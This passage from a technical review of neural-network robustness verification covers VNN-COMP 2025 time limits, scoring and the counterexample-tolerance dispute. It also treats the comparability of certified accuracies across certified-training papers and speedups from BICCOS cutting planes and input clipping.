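The two curves nearly agree up to 1,000 seconds. Under both, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds would settle between two and three per cent of the test images. Certified accuracy would rise by somewhat less, since not all settled images are certified. The curves diverge soon after 1,000 seconds. Raising the limit to 10,000 seconds would settle twice as many images under the logarithmic curve as under the power law, and more than three times as many per GPU hour.

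Extrapolation is therefore unsafe even when a curve fits the measured times perfectly. On the logarithmic curve, every image would be settled after about 19,000 seconds (a little over five hours), which is hard to believe for a search that can take exponential time. The power law assumes that more time will continue to settle the remaining images, but it will not help runs that stop for lack of memory.

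Reading the curve at shorter limits is much safer. If a verifier searches the same way whatever its limit, one run at 1,000 seconds also shows which images it would have certified at 100 or 250. This only requires saving each image's verdict and finishing time.

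## What time limits does VNN-COMP set, and what do its scores measure?

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in July 2026, as Ladner and colleagues report, and had already won in 2024 and 2025. The competition has run every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the entrants' verifiers on the same problems, with the same time limits. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced that the latest edition would follow similar procedures to the previous few, so the 2025 rules are a good guide to how the competition works. Unless another source is named, the rules and results below come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

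### Six hours per benchmark

An instance is one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark also chooses its time limits, which can differ from one instance to the next. The organisers require only that the limits within a benchmark add up to no more than six hours, or 21,600 seconds. If n instances share the same limit T, then

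n × T ≤ 21,600 seconds.

A benchmark of 100 instances can therefore allow 216 seconds for each, while one covering all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could allow only 2.16 seconds. At 1,000 seconds per image, a common limit in papers on certified training, a benchmark could include 21 images.

Most proposers use nearly the full six hours but divide them very differently:

| Benchmark | Instances | Limit for each | Sum of limits |
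|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 20 s | 6.0 h |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 6.0 h |
| traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 6.0 h |

The cap applies to the total of the time limits, not to the time verifiers actually use, because the organisers have to plan for every run timing out. With 25 benchmarks in 2025, that worst case came to 150 machine hours per verifier. Kaulen and colleagues set a limit of 100 seconds per image, and their runs averaged 21 hours for an MTL-IBP network on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Under the competition's rule, the same runs would count as 278 hours.

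### Machines and start-up time

Each team chooses one of three similarly priced machines from Amazon Web Services:

| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |

In 2025, four teams chose the A10G machine, three chose the machine without a GPU, and none chose the V100. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists the same three machines for 2024, when no team chose the V100 either.

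A verifier must load its software before it can start on a problem. The organisers measure this overhead by taking each verifier's shortest run time on trivial networks, then adjust its time limits to compensate. In 2025 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV, with α,β-CROWN at 6.0. Without the adjustment, NNV's startup would use 71% of the 20 seconds allowed on safeNLP. The published run times appear to include the overhead, which would explain why a few successful runs on CIFAR-100 lasted 102 or 105 seconds under a limit of 100.

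### Points

A verifier earns ten points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". Guessing therefore rarely pays. If a verifier's answers are right with probability p, it gains points on average only when

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must exceed 15/16, or 93.75%.

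The organisers then convert the points on each benchmark to a score, in which the best verifier gets 100 and the others get a proportional share. A verifier's final result is the sum of its scores. A verifier can score 100 without solving every instance. On the ViT benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 125 of 200 instances and scored 100, because no other verifier solved more. PyRAT solved 83 and scored 66.4. The conversion also gives every benchmark equal weight, so the 12 instances of a small control-systems benchmark count for as much as the 1,080 of safeNLP.

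A verifier earns no extra points for speed as long as it meets the time limit. On the first ACAS Xu property, nnenum took 1.4 seconds, α,β-CROWN 8.5 and NeuralSAT 18.1, and each earned ten points. Earlier editions gave a bonus for fast answers, but the organisers had dropped it by 2024.

The organisers standardised file formats and hardware in 2021, then fully automated the evaluation and standardised the counterexample format in 2022. They have since raised the penalty for wrong answers. In 2024 they split the competition into a regular track, for benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted to include, and an extended track for the rest. The six-hour cap, the machines and the points stayed the same from 2024 to 2025.

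Total scores from different years are not comparable, because the set of benchmarks changes. The regular track had 12 benchmarks in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so the highest possible total rose from 1,200 to 1,600. Rankings can also change a lot in a year. NeuralSAT, for example, came last of eight in 2024 and second in 2025.

### How proposers choose the images

Benchmark proposers remove many of the easy test images. Fast bounds or a quick attack would settle most images in a random sample, so it would be a poor way to compare verifiers.

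The ViT benchmark uses two small vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) trained on CIFAR-10. The property to verify is robustness at ε = 1/255. The proposers ran a gradient-guided attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each and removed every image on which it succeeded. They also removed the images that a fast method similar to CROWN could easily prove robust. They kept 100 random images per network from the rest and set a time limit of 100 seconds per image.

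For CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, they used two residual networks and again kept 100 images for each. They removed the images that CROWN could verify but left in some fragile ones, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that report false proofs. They filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way and kept 200 images for one residual network.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed all three of these benchmarks, so it chose the limits and filters for problems its own verifier then competed on. Other teams do the same. As safeguards, the images are selected at random, and teams must fix their verifiers' settings before the organisers publish the final instances. But a team will naturally propose networks its verifier supports, and only three verifiers solved any ViT instances.

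Some benchmark proposers make existing problems harder instead of looking for new ones. The Relusplitter tool rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of instances and PyRAT solved 35.0%.

### Results on three image benchmarks

The table shows the 2025 results on these three benchmarks, each with 200 instances. Each cell lists, in order, the number of images proven robust, refuted, answered wrongly and left unresolved. The counts are based on a small tolerance for checking counterexamples, for reasons explained below.

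| Verifier | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 / 29 / 0 / 71 | 137 / 38 / 0 / 25 | 125 / 0 / 0 / 75 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 / 25 / 4 / 84 | 116 / 37 / 1 / 46 | 67 / 0 / 0 / 133 |
| PyRAT | 61 / 25 / 0 / 114 | 68 / 35 / 0 / 97 | 83 / 0 / 0 / 117 |
| CORA | 0 / 10 / 0 / 190 | 0 / 5 / 0 / 195 | – |
| NNV | 171 / 0 / 19 / 10 | 0 / 1 / 0 / 199 | – |

Nobody found a counterexample on the ViT benchmark, as expected, because a strong attack had already been used to filter out the fragile images. Some images were left unresolved because the verifier crashed or failed early, and others because it timed out.

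On CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT gave 112 correct answers and PyRAT gave 86, but this lead depends on the time limit. About 40% of NeuralSAT's correct answers took more than 50 seconds, compared with 15% of PyRAT's (13 answers). With a 50-second limit, each would have had about 70. PyRAT settled seven images after the 80-second mark and NeuralSAT about as many, so both would probably have solved more with a limit longer than 100 seconds.

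The time limit seems to matter mainly for proofs. Both verifiers found 25 counterexamples and returned roughly 25 answers at around nine seconds each, including six seconds of start-up, so these fast answers were probably the counterexamples. The proofs took much longer, and their times varied more between verifiers. For one image, the proof took α,β-CROWN 16.9 seconds, NeuralSAT 81.2 seconds and PyRAT 88.9 seconds, although PyRAT ran without a GPU.

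### The dispute over counterexamples

When a verifier reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it to check that the property fails. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some counterexamples were valid on one machine but not on another. This happens because processors can add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding then changes the last digits of the result. A wrong class that leads by 0.0000002 on one machine may trail the correct class by 0.0000001 on another.

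The organisers therefore published two rankings. With zero tolerance, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property on the evaluation machine. With small tolerance, it also counts if it comes within 10⁻⁶ of violating the property.

| Verifier | Score, zero tolerance | Score, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
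| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 |

Only NNV and nnenum change places between the zero-tolerance and small-tolerance rankings, swapping fifth and sixth. The swap comes from 19 images in the CIFAR-100 benchmark. With zero tolerance, NNV had 190 accepted proofs there, more than any other verifier, and scored 100. With small tolerance, 19 of those proofs were wrong. NNV earned 1,710 points for its correct answers but lost 2,850 for the wrong ones, which reduced its score on the benchmark to zero. It was right on 90% of its answers, below the 93.75% needed to break even.

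The change also affected verifiers whose answers stayed the same. α,β-CROWN's score on CIFAR-100 rose from 67.9 to 100 because NNV was no longer ahead of it.

The small-tolerance ranking is more believable. On CIFAR-100, the zero-tolerance ranking credits NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. That makes 219 answers on 200 images, so the two tools must have earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 images. All 50 instances in the SoundnessBench benchmark have hidden counterexamples, so any proof there must be false. NeuralSAT earned points for 12 such proofs and CORA for 18 with zero tolerance, but both were penalized for them with small tolerance.

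A tolerance can also penalise a correct proof if the true margin is positive but smaller than a millionth. PyRAT was penalised for two proofs on a benchmark about camera movements, either for this reason or because it made an error. Its developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding, so the proofs may have been correct.

NNV's other 171 proofs on CIFAR-100 are also doubtful. Of the 29 images that α,β-CROWN refuted, NNV gave no answer on ten and reported a proof on 19. It also reported a proof on every other image, including all 71 that α,β-CROWN could not resolve. Each of these answers took between 74 and 80 seconds, whereas branch-and-bound proof times usually vary widely between images. The answers probably came from a method the NNV team had added, based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees. If so, they do not count as proofs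 for certified accuracy, even where they are correct.

### Why the share of instances solved is not certified accuracy

On the ViT benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 62.5% of the instances. Certified accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy, which is 59.78% and 62.21% for the two networks. The score is higher than both only because the proposers had already removed the images that the networks misclassify and those that the attack could break.

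The share of instances solved also counts counterexamples as successes, whereas certified accuracy counts them as failures. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances of SoundnessBench but proved none. On a benchmark from the CORA team that includes networks with no robustness training, it solved 85% of 180 instances but proved only 12%. Across the regular track, 1,082 of its 2,575 correct answers were counterexamples.

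Removing the easy proofs has the opposite effect, because those images would all count towards certified accuracy. To estimate certified accuracy from a filtered benchmark, we would have to add them back. Suppose that fast bounds prove P of the N test images, that R images remain after filtering, and that the verifier proves a share p of a random sample from those R. Then

certified accuracy ≈ (P + p × R) ÷ N.

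Two invented networks show how much this matters. The verifier proves 62 of 100 sampled images for each:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Test images (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Misclassified or broken by the attack | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Proven by fast bounds (P) | 3,000 | 500 |
| Left after filtering (R) | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Share of the sample proven (p) | 62% | 62% |
| Estimated certified accuracy | 39.3% | 29.8% |

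The two networks would have identical results in the competition, but their certified accuracies differ by almost ten points. Because the sample has only 100 images, p could be off by nearly ten points either way, which would shift certified accuracy by about 1.4 points for network A and 3.8 for network B. Proposers learn P and R when they filter a whole test set, so readers could estimate certified accuracy if both counts were published with each benchmark.

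## Can certified accuracies from different papers be compared?

Three papers report certified accuracies of 63.24%, 64.41% and 64.61% for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Each figure comes from separately trained networks and a different complete verifier, so the figures alone can't show whether the training, the tuning or the verification improved. Differences of several points between papers usually reflect real differences between networks, but a difference of less than about one point can easily come from the way accuracy was measured.

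### The protocols behind the main results

The table lists the protocols and certified accuracies of the best-known recent results on CNN7. The accuracies in the first four rows are published figures that Mao and colleagues collected to compare with their own. The last two rows show MTL-IBP because it had the highest certified accuracy in both studies.

| Source | Training method | Verifier | Limit per image | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
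|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Training* | SABR | MN-BaB | same settings as *TAPS* | 62.84% | 35.13% | 20.46% |
| *TAPS* | TAPS | MN-BaB | 1,000 s | 61.56% | 35.10% | 20.82% |
| *TAPS* | STAPS | MN-BaB | 1,000 s | 62.98% | 34.65% | 22.16% |
| *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* | MTL-IBP | OVAL | 1,800 s, may stop early | 63.24% | 35.44% | 26.09% |
| Mao and colleagues | MTL-IBP | MN-BaB | 1,000 s | 64.41% | 35.41% | 27.73% |
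| Kaulen and colleagues | MTL-IBP | α,β-CROWN | 1,000 s | 64.61% | 35.74% | 30.67% |

The last two studies used all 10,000 test images. The older figures are also consistent with a full test set. A sample of 1,000 images could not give an accuracy such as 62.84%, because each image would count for 0.1 percentage points.

The same time limit allows more computation on a faster GPU, and the papers used different GPUs. The SABR and TAPS papers used a Titan RTX. Mao and colleagues used an L4 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for TinyImageNet, and an RTX 2080 Ti for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues used an H100, which is much faster than any of these. If one GPU bounds subproblems five times as fast as another, a verifier can search as much in 1,000 seconds on the faster GPU as in 5,000 seconds on the slower one.

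Even specialists can get these details wrong. Kaulen and colleagues cite the MTL-IBP paper as an example of a 1,000-second limit, but the limit in that paper was 1,800 seconds.

### Comparisons with copied numbers

Certifying a single network can take days of GPU time, so researchers who propose a new training method usually copy older networks' accuracies from earlier papers instead of certifying those networks again. Mao and colleagues argue that comparisons with these copied figures are unfair because the earlier papers used different verifiers and computing budgets.

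At 2/255, the published certified accuracies are 62.84% for SABR and 52.85% for IBP. SABR's figure comes from a complete verifier, whereas Kaulen and colleagues treat IBP's as a result from fast bounds. On the benchmark's IBP network, MN-BaB certified 1.8 percentage points more than interval bounds did, so the difference in verifiers alone may account for almost two of the ten points between SABR and IBP.

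Replacing one complete verifier with another seems to matter much less. Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB and OVAL on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. At 2/255, both verifiers certified 6,436 images, neither certified 3,549, and only one certified the remaining 15. At 8/255, they disagreed on nine images. Among the networks in the benchmark, only the MTL-IBP ones are consistent with these counts. If those were the networks tested, OVAL certified five more images than MN-BaB at 2/255 and one more at 8/255, a difference of at most 0.05 percentage points.

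The time limit could have a larger effect. The published result for MTL-IBP at 2/255 is 0.26 points above the one for STAPS, but its verifier had 1,800 seconds per image instead of 1,000. According to the two curves fitted earlier to Kaulen and colleagues' running times, a verifier would settle another 0.4% to 0.7% of the test images in those extra 800 seconds. Some of these images would be fragile, and the verifier for MTL-IBP sometimes stopped early. Still, the longer limit could plausibly explain the whole difference.

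Mao and colleagues retrained every method with the same code and certified all the networks with MN-BaB. The table shows how one method's lead over another changed, in percentage points of certified accuracy. A negative number means the order reversed.

| Setting | Comparison | Published lead | Lead in the re-run | Mean lead over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP over IBP | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
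| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP over SABR | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP over STAPS | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP over IBP | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR over IBP | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP over IBP | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.62 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR over CROWN-IBP | 2.53 | −1.18 | −0.55 |

The leads of eight to ten points shrink but remain clear. Most of the leads below half a point are too small to distinguish from chance. For example, MTL-IBP and STAPS differ by 0.04 points on average at 2/255, while the standard deviations across seeds are 0.37 and 0.27. SABR's 2.5-point lead over CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet reversed once both had the same treatment.

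### Ruling out the verifier as an explanation

Adversarial accuracy can sometimes show that a gain is real even when the protocols differ, because it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If

certified accuracy of the new network > adversarial accuracy of the old network,

the new network is more robust on that test set. No verifier or time limit could have raised the old network's certified accuracy that far. The argument requires the same test images and the same ε, and a verifier without bugs.

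The table applies this test to the highest certified accuracies that Kaulen and colleagues list for each method, compared with the earlier benchmark.

| Setting and method | Certified, Mao and colleagues | Adversarial, Mao and colleagues | Certified, Kaulen and colleagues | Could the verifier explain the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 64.61% | yes |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 64.49% | yes |
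| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 57.28% | 60.94% | no |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 32.59% | 32.77% | 34.78% | no |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, SABR | 20.96% | 21.16% | 28.86% | no |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, MTL-IBP | 27.73% | 28.49% | 30.67% | no |

In the last four rows, the newer networks must be more robust. For MTL-IBP and SABR at 2/255, a faster GPU and a different verifier might explain all of the small gain. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as similar performance, because that was the largest standard deviation they found between seeds.

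### Effects that the re-runs cannot separate

A network may be more robust because the researchers tuned it better, not because their training method is better. Mao and colleagues changed the tuning, the regularisation, parts of the training code and sometimes the verifier, and say they cannot fully separate the effects.

One of the code changes concerns batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch of images. Some earlier code updated these averages more than once per training step, so the loss could not combine ordinary and perturbed images. The corrected code allows this combination and makes the weight of each part another setting to tune, so the benefit of tuning it depends on the correction. The older papers also reported the best of three random seeds, while the benchmark used one fixed seed throughout.

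The published certified accuracy for IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3 is 93.10%. Mao and colleagues got 93.18% with the same settings in their own code, and 93.80% after further tuning. Most of the gain thus seems to come from tuning, though they warn that this breakdown is rough and doesn't truly separate the effects of the code and the tuning.

Certified accuracy can also drop when published settings are used with new code. Kaulen and colleagues retrained MTL-IBP for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with its original settings and got 32.33% under fast bounds, compared with the published 34.64%. They call the differences between their code and earlier code negligible, but this 2.31-point gap is larger than any published lead over IBP at that radius. Larger training batches may be part of the reason. Kaulen and colleagues used 512 images per batch, while earlier work usually used 128, and their preliminary tests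 had shown that larger batches hurt certified training.

Both studies also tuned their settings on the test set, as is common in the field. This favours whoever tunes the most. When Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on a validation set made up of 20% of the training images, every Pareto front at 2/255 was worse than the one tuned on the test set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. If the networks also trained on fewer images, that may explain some of the drop.

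### Ten images and "≈ 0"

Mao and colleagues list a certified accuracy of "≈ 0" for all ten of their adversarially trained networks, two in each of five settings. Each entry means that MN-BaB certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures in a random sample would still allow a certified accuracy of up to 26%, as calculated earlier. A hundred failures would have lowered that limit to 3%, but the runs would have taken up to 28 GPU hours per network.

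These entries are poor measures of robustness. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the network trained with EDAC has an adversarial accuracy of 98.95%, slightly higher than the 98.58% of the network trained with TAPS. Mao and colleagues write that certified training raises certified accuracy from almost 0% to 98.52%. MN-BaB can therefore prove much more within 1,000 seconds, but the EDAC network may be just as robust.

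Not all adversarially trained networks have a certified accuracy near zero. Tjeng and colleagues used a MILP solver to certify 92.79% of MNIST images at the same radius for one such network, though it had only 4,804 ReLUs, while CNN7 has more than ten million parameters. The "≈ 0" therefore applies to a particular architecture, verifier and time limit, and a paper that copies it should include those details.

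### Short limits and large networks

A larger network needs more computation and memory for each subproblem, so a verifier processes fewer subproblems in the same time. A short time limit may therefore make the larger network look less robust than it is.

The warning from Kaulen and colleagues mentioned earlier is about their own comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a 300-second limit. They tested a five-layer network (CNN5), a nine-layer network (CNN9), and narrow and wide versions of CNN7. The wide CNN7 did very well overall even with the short limit.

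The papers' running times allow a rough check of whether their certified accuracies can be compared. The table shows the most percentage points that extra time could add to certified accuracy, calculated as before from the mean time per image and the time limit.

| Architecture | MTL-IBP | SABR | CROWN-IBP | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Narrow CNN7 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
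| Wide CNN7 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| CNN9 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The wide CNN7 has more room to improve than the narrow one with SABR, CROWN-IBP and IBP, which fits the warning, but less with MTL-IBP. These are only upper limits on the possible improvement, and the networks also differ in their training settings, so the size of the bias is unknown.

The standard CNN7 may also have had the advantage of a longer time limit than the other networks. Kaulen and colleagues give its running times in this setting for limits of 100 and 1,000 seconds, but not for 300. If they reused the 1,000-second results to compare architectures, its limit per image was more than three times that of the other networks.

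### How papers count unresolved images

Papers on certified training count unresolved images as failures, but other papers that use the same verifiers sometimes leave them out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, mentioned earlier for its 45-second limit, is one example. It tests whether a circuit still gives nearly the same output as the whole network when the input varies within ε.

Leaving out timeouts has only a small effect on the main results. On TaxiNet, a set of runway images, 5% of the queries timed out. The reported share of robust circuits, 9.5%, is 9 of the 95 queries that finished. Counting the timeouts as failures would give 9%, and the true share could be as high as 14% if all the timed-out queries were robust.

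The effect is larger in an additional experiment that varies how closely the circuit must match the network. At the strictest setting on TaxiNet, the reported share of robust circuits is 32.1% with a standard error of 5.2 points, which fits 26 out of 81. That would mean 19 of the 100 queries timed out. The same reconstruction for all five settings gives an average timeout rate of 8.6%, which matches the paper's average. Counting the timeouts as failures would lower the share to 26%, and the true share could be from 26% to 45%.

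The paper argues that the sampling method that produced these circuits is unreliable. Leaving out the timeouts makes the method look better than counting them as failures would, so the choice does not favour the paper's argument. But the 32.1% figure measures a different quantity from a certified accuracy in another paper.

Besides reaching the time limit, a verifier may leave an image unresolved because it runs out of memory, meets an operation it does not support, or crashes. More time helps with none of these other problems, though a smaller batch or a GPU with more memory may prevent memory errors. Kaulen and colleagues used the largest batch size that their H100 could hold, which was 1,024 subproblems for the standard CNN7 on CIFAR-10 and 512 for the wide one. Someone who copied those settings on a GPU with less memory could get memory errors on images that were certified on the H100.

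An invented example shows how much the counting rule matters. Suppose that a verifier gives these results on 1,000 test images for each of two networks:

| Outcome | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Proven robust | 600 | 560 |
| Misclassified or refuted | 300 | 240 |
| Timed out | 90 | 120 |
| Out of memory or other error | 10 | 80 |

The reported result then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Network A | Network B |
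|---|---|---|
| Count all unresolved images as failures | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| Exclude timeouts, count errors as failures | 65.9% | 63.6% |
| Exclude all unresolved images | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Report unresolved images separately | 60.0% proven, 10.0% unresolved | 56.0% proven, 20.0% unresolved |

Network A is ahead under the first two rules and network B under the third. The true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70% for A and between 56% and 76% for B, so either network could be more robust, but only the last rule shows this. The third rule puts B ahead only because excluding all unresolved images raises the score of a network that is hard to verify.

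### What a paper needs to report

To reproduce a certified accuracy, other researchers need to know:

- the trained weights, how the network scales its input, the exact ε, and whether perturbed pixels must stay within the valid range
- which test images the verifier ran on, and how many
- the verifier's version and settings, including the batch size, the branching rule and any rule for stopping early
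- the time limit, whether it includes the attack and the fast bounds, and how many images shared a GPU
- the GPU model, its memory and the number of CPU cores
- the number of images in each category: misclassified, refuted, proven, timed out, out of memory and other errors
- how many configurations the authors tried, which images they used for tuning, and whether the result is from one seed, the best of several or their mean

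Mao and colleagues have released their code and trained networks, so anyone can run a different verifier on the same weights and compare the results without any differences in training. Kaulen and colleagues have released their code and describe their hardware and software versions in detail. They also kept α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration to avoid favouring one training method or architecture. Neither paper lists the number of timeouts for each network.

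If papers published a file with the verifier's verdict, running time and reason for stopping on each image, readers could apply the same counting rule to two papers and compare them at the shorter of their time limits. They would still have to allow for differences between the GPUs.

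## How can the same certified accuracy be reached with less compute?

Most of the GPU time for certifying a test set goes to runs that end without a verdict. Such runs take an estimated 98 to 105 of the 131 hours that Kaulen and colleagues needed for an average MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, based on the two curves fitted earlier. Making the easy proofs faster therefore saves little. Cutting the total requires settling the hard images sooner, giving up on them sooner, or running the verifier on fewer networks or images.

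### Reusing proofs from elsewhere in the search

Once an ordinary branch-and-bound search has closed a subproblem, it makes no further use of the proof. BICCOS, the method introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turns closed subproblems into cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds on the cases still open. Let aᵢ be 1 if ReLU i is active and 0 if it is inactive, as in the MILP encoding. If the verifier has proven the case in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive, every remaining case satisfies a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1. In general, a closed subproblem with the ReLUs in set A active and those in set I inactive gives

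(sum of aᵢ over A) − (sum of aᵢ over I) ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of ReLUs in A. The bounding method lets each aᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, so the inequality can raise a bound even where the search has not yet split those ReLUs.

Such a cut initially has no effect within its own search tree. For example, if the search on the toy network from earlier, with margin 0.3 + ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), splits x + 1 and then proves the case where both ReLUs are active, the cut is a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. This already holds in the other half of the tree, where a₁ is 0. BICCOS therefore drops some of the conditions and checks whether the bound stays positive without them. Here x − 1 ≥ 0 alone gives a bound of 1.3, so the cut becomes a₂ ≤ 0. The second ReLU is then inactive in every case left to prove, and the other half gets a bound of 0.3 without another split. In such a small tree, the check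 and the recomputed bound take as much compute as the two bounds they save, but in a search with thousands of open subproblems, one cut can close many.

Before the main search, BICCOS also grows several shallow trees with different first splits, because a cut from one tree can immediately help in another. It then continues with only one tree.

### Clipping the ball

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN usually compute the ranges of the hidden ReLUs once and keep them for the whole search, because recomputing them is slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the split conditions to shrink the input region, then updates the ranges from stored linear bounds. In one example in the paper, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while recomputing the ranges takes ten.

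In the toy network, x lies between −2 and −1 in the half where x + 1 < 0. There x − 1 lies between −3 and −2, so the second ReLU is inactive and the bound is 0.3. In the other half, x lies between −1 and 2, the upper line for ReLU(x − 1) becomes (x + 1)/3, and the bound is again 0.3. The search ends after computing three bounds instead of seven.

With more than one input, a split usually leaves a region that is no longer a box. Suppose two inputs range from −1 to 1 and a split leaves only the points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Relaxed clipping takes the smallest box around them, in which each input runs from −1 to 0. For a later ReLU whose input is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, this lowers the upper limit from 2.5 to 0.5, so the ReLU is still unstable. Complete clipping uses the inequality itself. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, the largest value over the box of

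x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 − β(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

is a valid upper limit. At β = 1 it is −0.5, which shows that the ReLU is inactive.

Complete clipping applies the multiplier method of β-CROWN to the hidden ranges. For a single inequality, the verifier finds the best multiplier β exactly by sorting the values at which a coefficient changes sign. For several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy. Complete clipping still needs a separate calculation for every ReLU it improves, so on large networks it treats only the ReLUs with the highest scores from the BaBSR branching rule.

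### What better search saves

The table shows the certified accuracy and average time that Zhou and colleagues reported. The β-CROWN column is α,β-CROWN without cuts or clipping. CNN-A-Adv and CNN-B-Adv are adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, tested at ε = 2/255. The last two rows are competition benchmarks from 2024.

| Test cases | β-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping | Upper bound |
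|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 5.3 s | 48.5%, 3.9 s | 45.5%, 1.4 s | 48.5%, 3.1 s | 50.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47.0%, 8.3 s | 51.0%, 10.8 s | 49.0%, 7.5 s | 51.5%, 7.7 s | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 8.2 s | 60.5%, 8.8 s | 63.0%, 6.6 s | 65.5%, 8.2 s | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5%, 8.7 s | 69.0%, 9.7 s | 70.0%, 9.5 s | 72.0%, 10.5 s | 78.5% |

These averages overstate the saving because they exclude images that time out. On CNN-A-Adv, clipping cuts β-CROWN's average by almost three quarters at the same certified accuracy. The percentages fit a set of 200 images, of which 91 are certified and nine make up the gap between the certified accuracy and the upper bound. If those nine each run to a limit of 200 seconds, they take 1,800 seconds with or without clipping, and the total falls only from about 2,280 to 1,920 seconds, or 16%. On CIFAR-100, with a limit of 100 seconds, the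 same calculation gives 5,870 seconds for the first method and 4,770 for the last. That saving comes entirely from certifying 12 more images before they time out.

The gains also depend on settings. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reports 54.5% certified accuracy for BICCOS on CNN-B-Adv at 200 seconds, three percentage points above the best result in the table above. That run used a mode that switches on extra trees and solver-generated cuts where they seem worthwhile. Without either, BICCOS reached 52.0%, so Zhou and colleagues may have run it with fewer options for the table.

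Fewer subproblems do not always mean less time. On CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS in its automatic mode reduced the average number of subproblems on hard proven images from about 63,800 to 9,900, but the average time per image fell only from 5.2 to 4.3 seconds. On another network, CNN-A-Mix-4, the number rose from about 1,600 to 10,100. Some of that rise may come from the ten extra images BICCOS certified, which were presumably hard. The extra trees add two to ten seconds per image, and strengthening the cuts adds three to 20 seconds on hard images. With a very short time limit, the cuts may take more time than they save.

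Clipping has the same problem on benchmarks where the verifier splits the input instead of the ReLUs. ACAS Xu is the aircraft benchmark described earlier, lsnc concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks used in computer systems. The table gives total subproblems and total time.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
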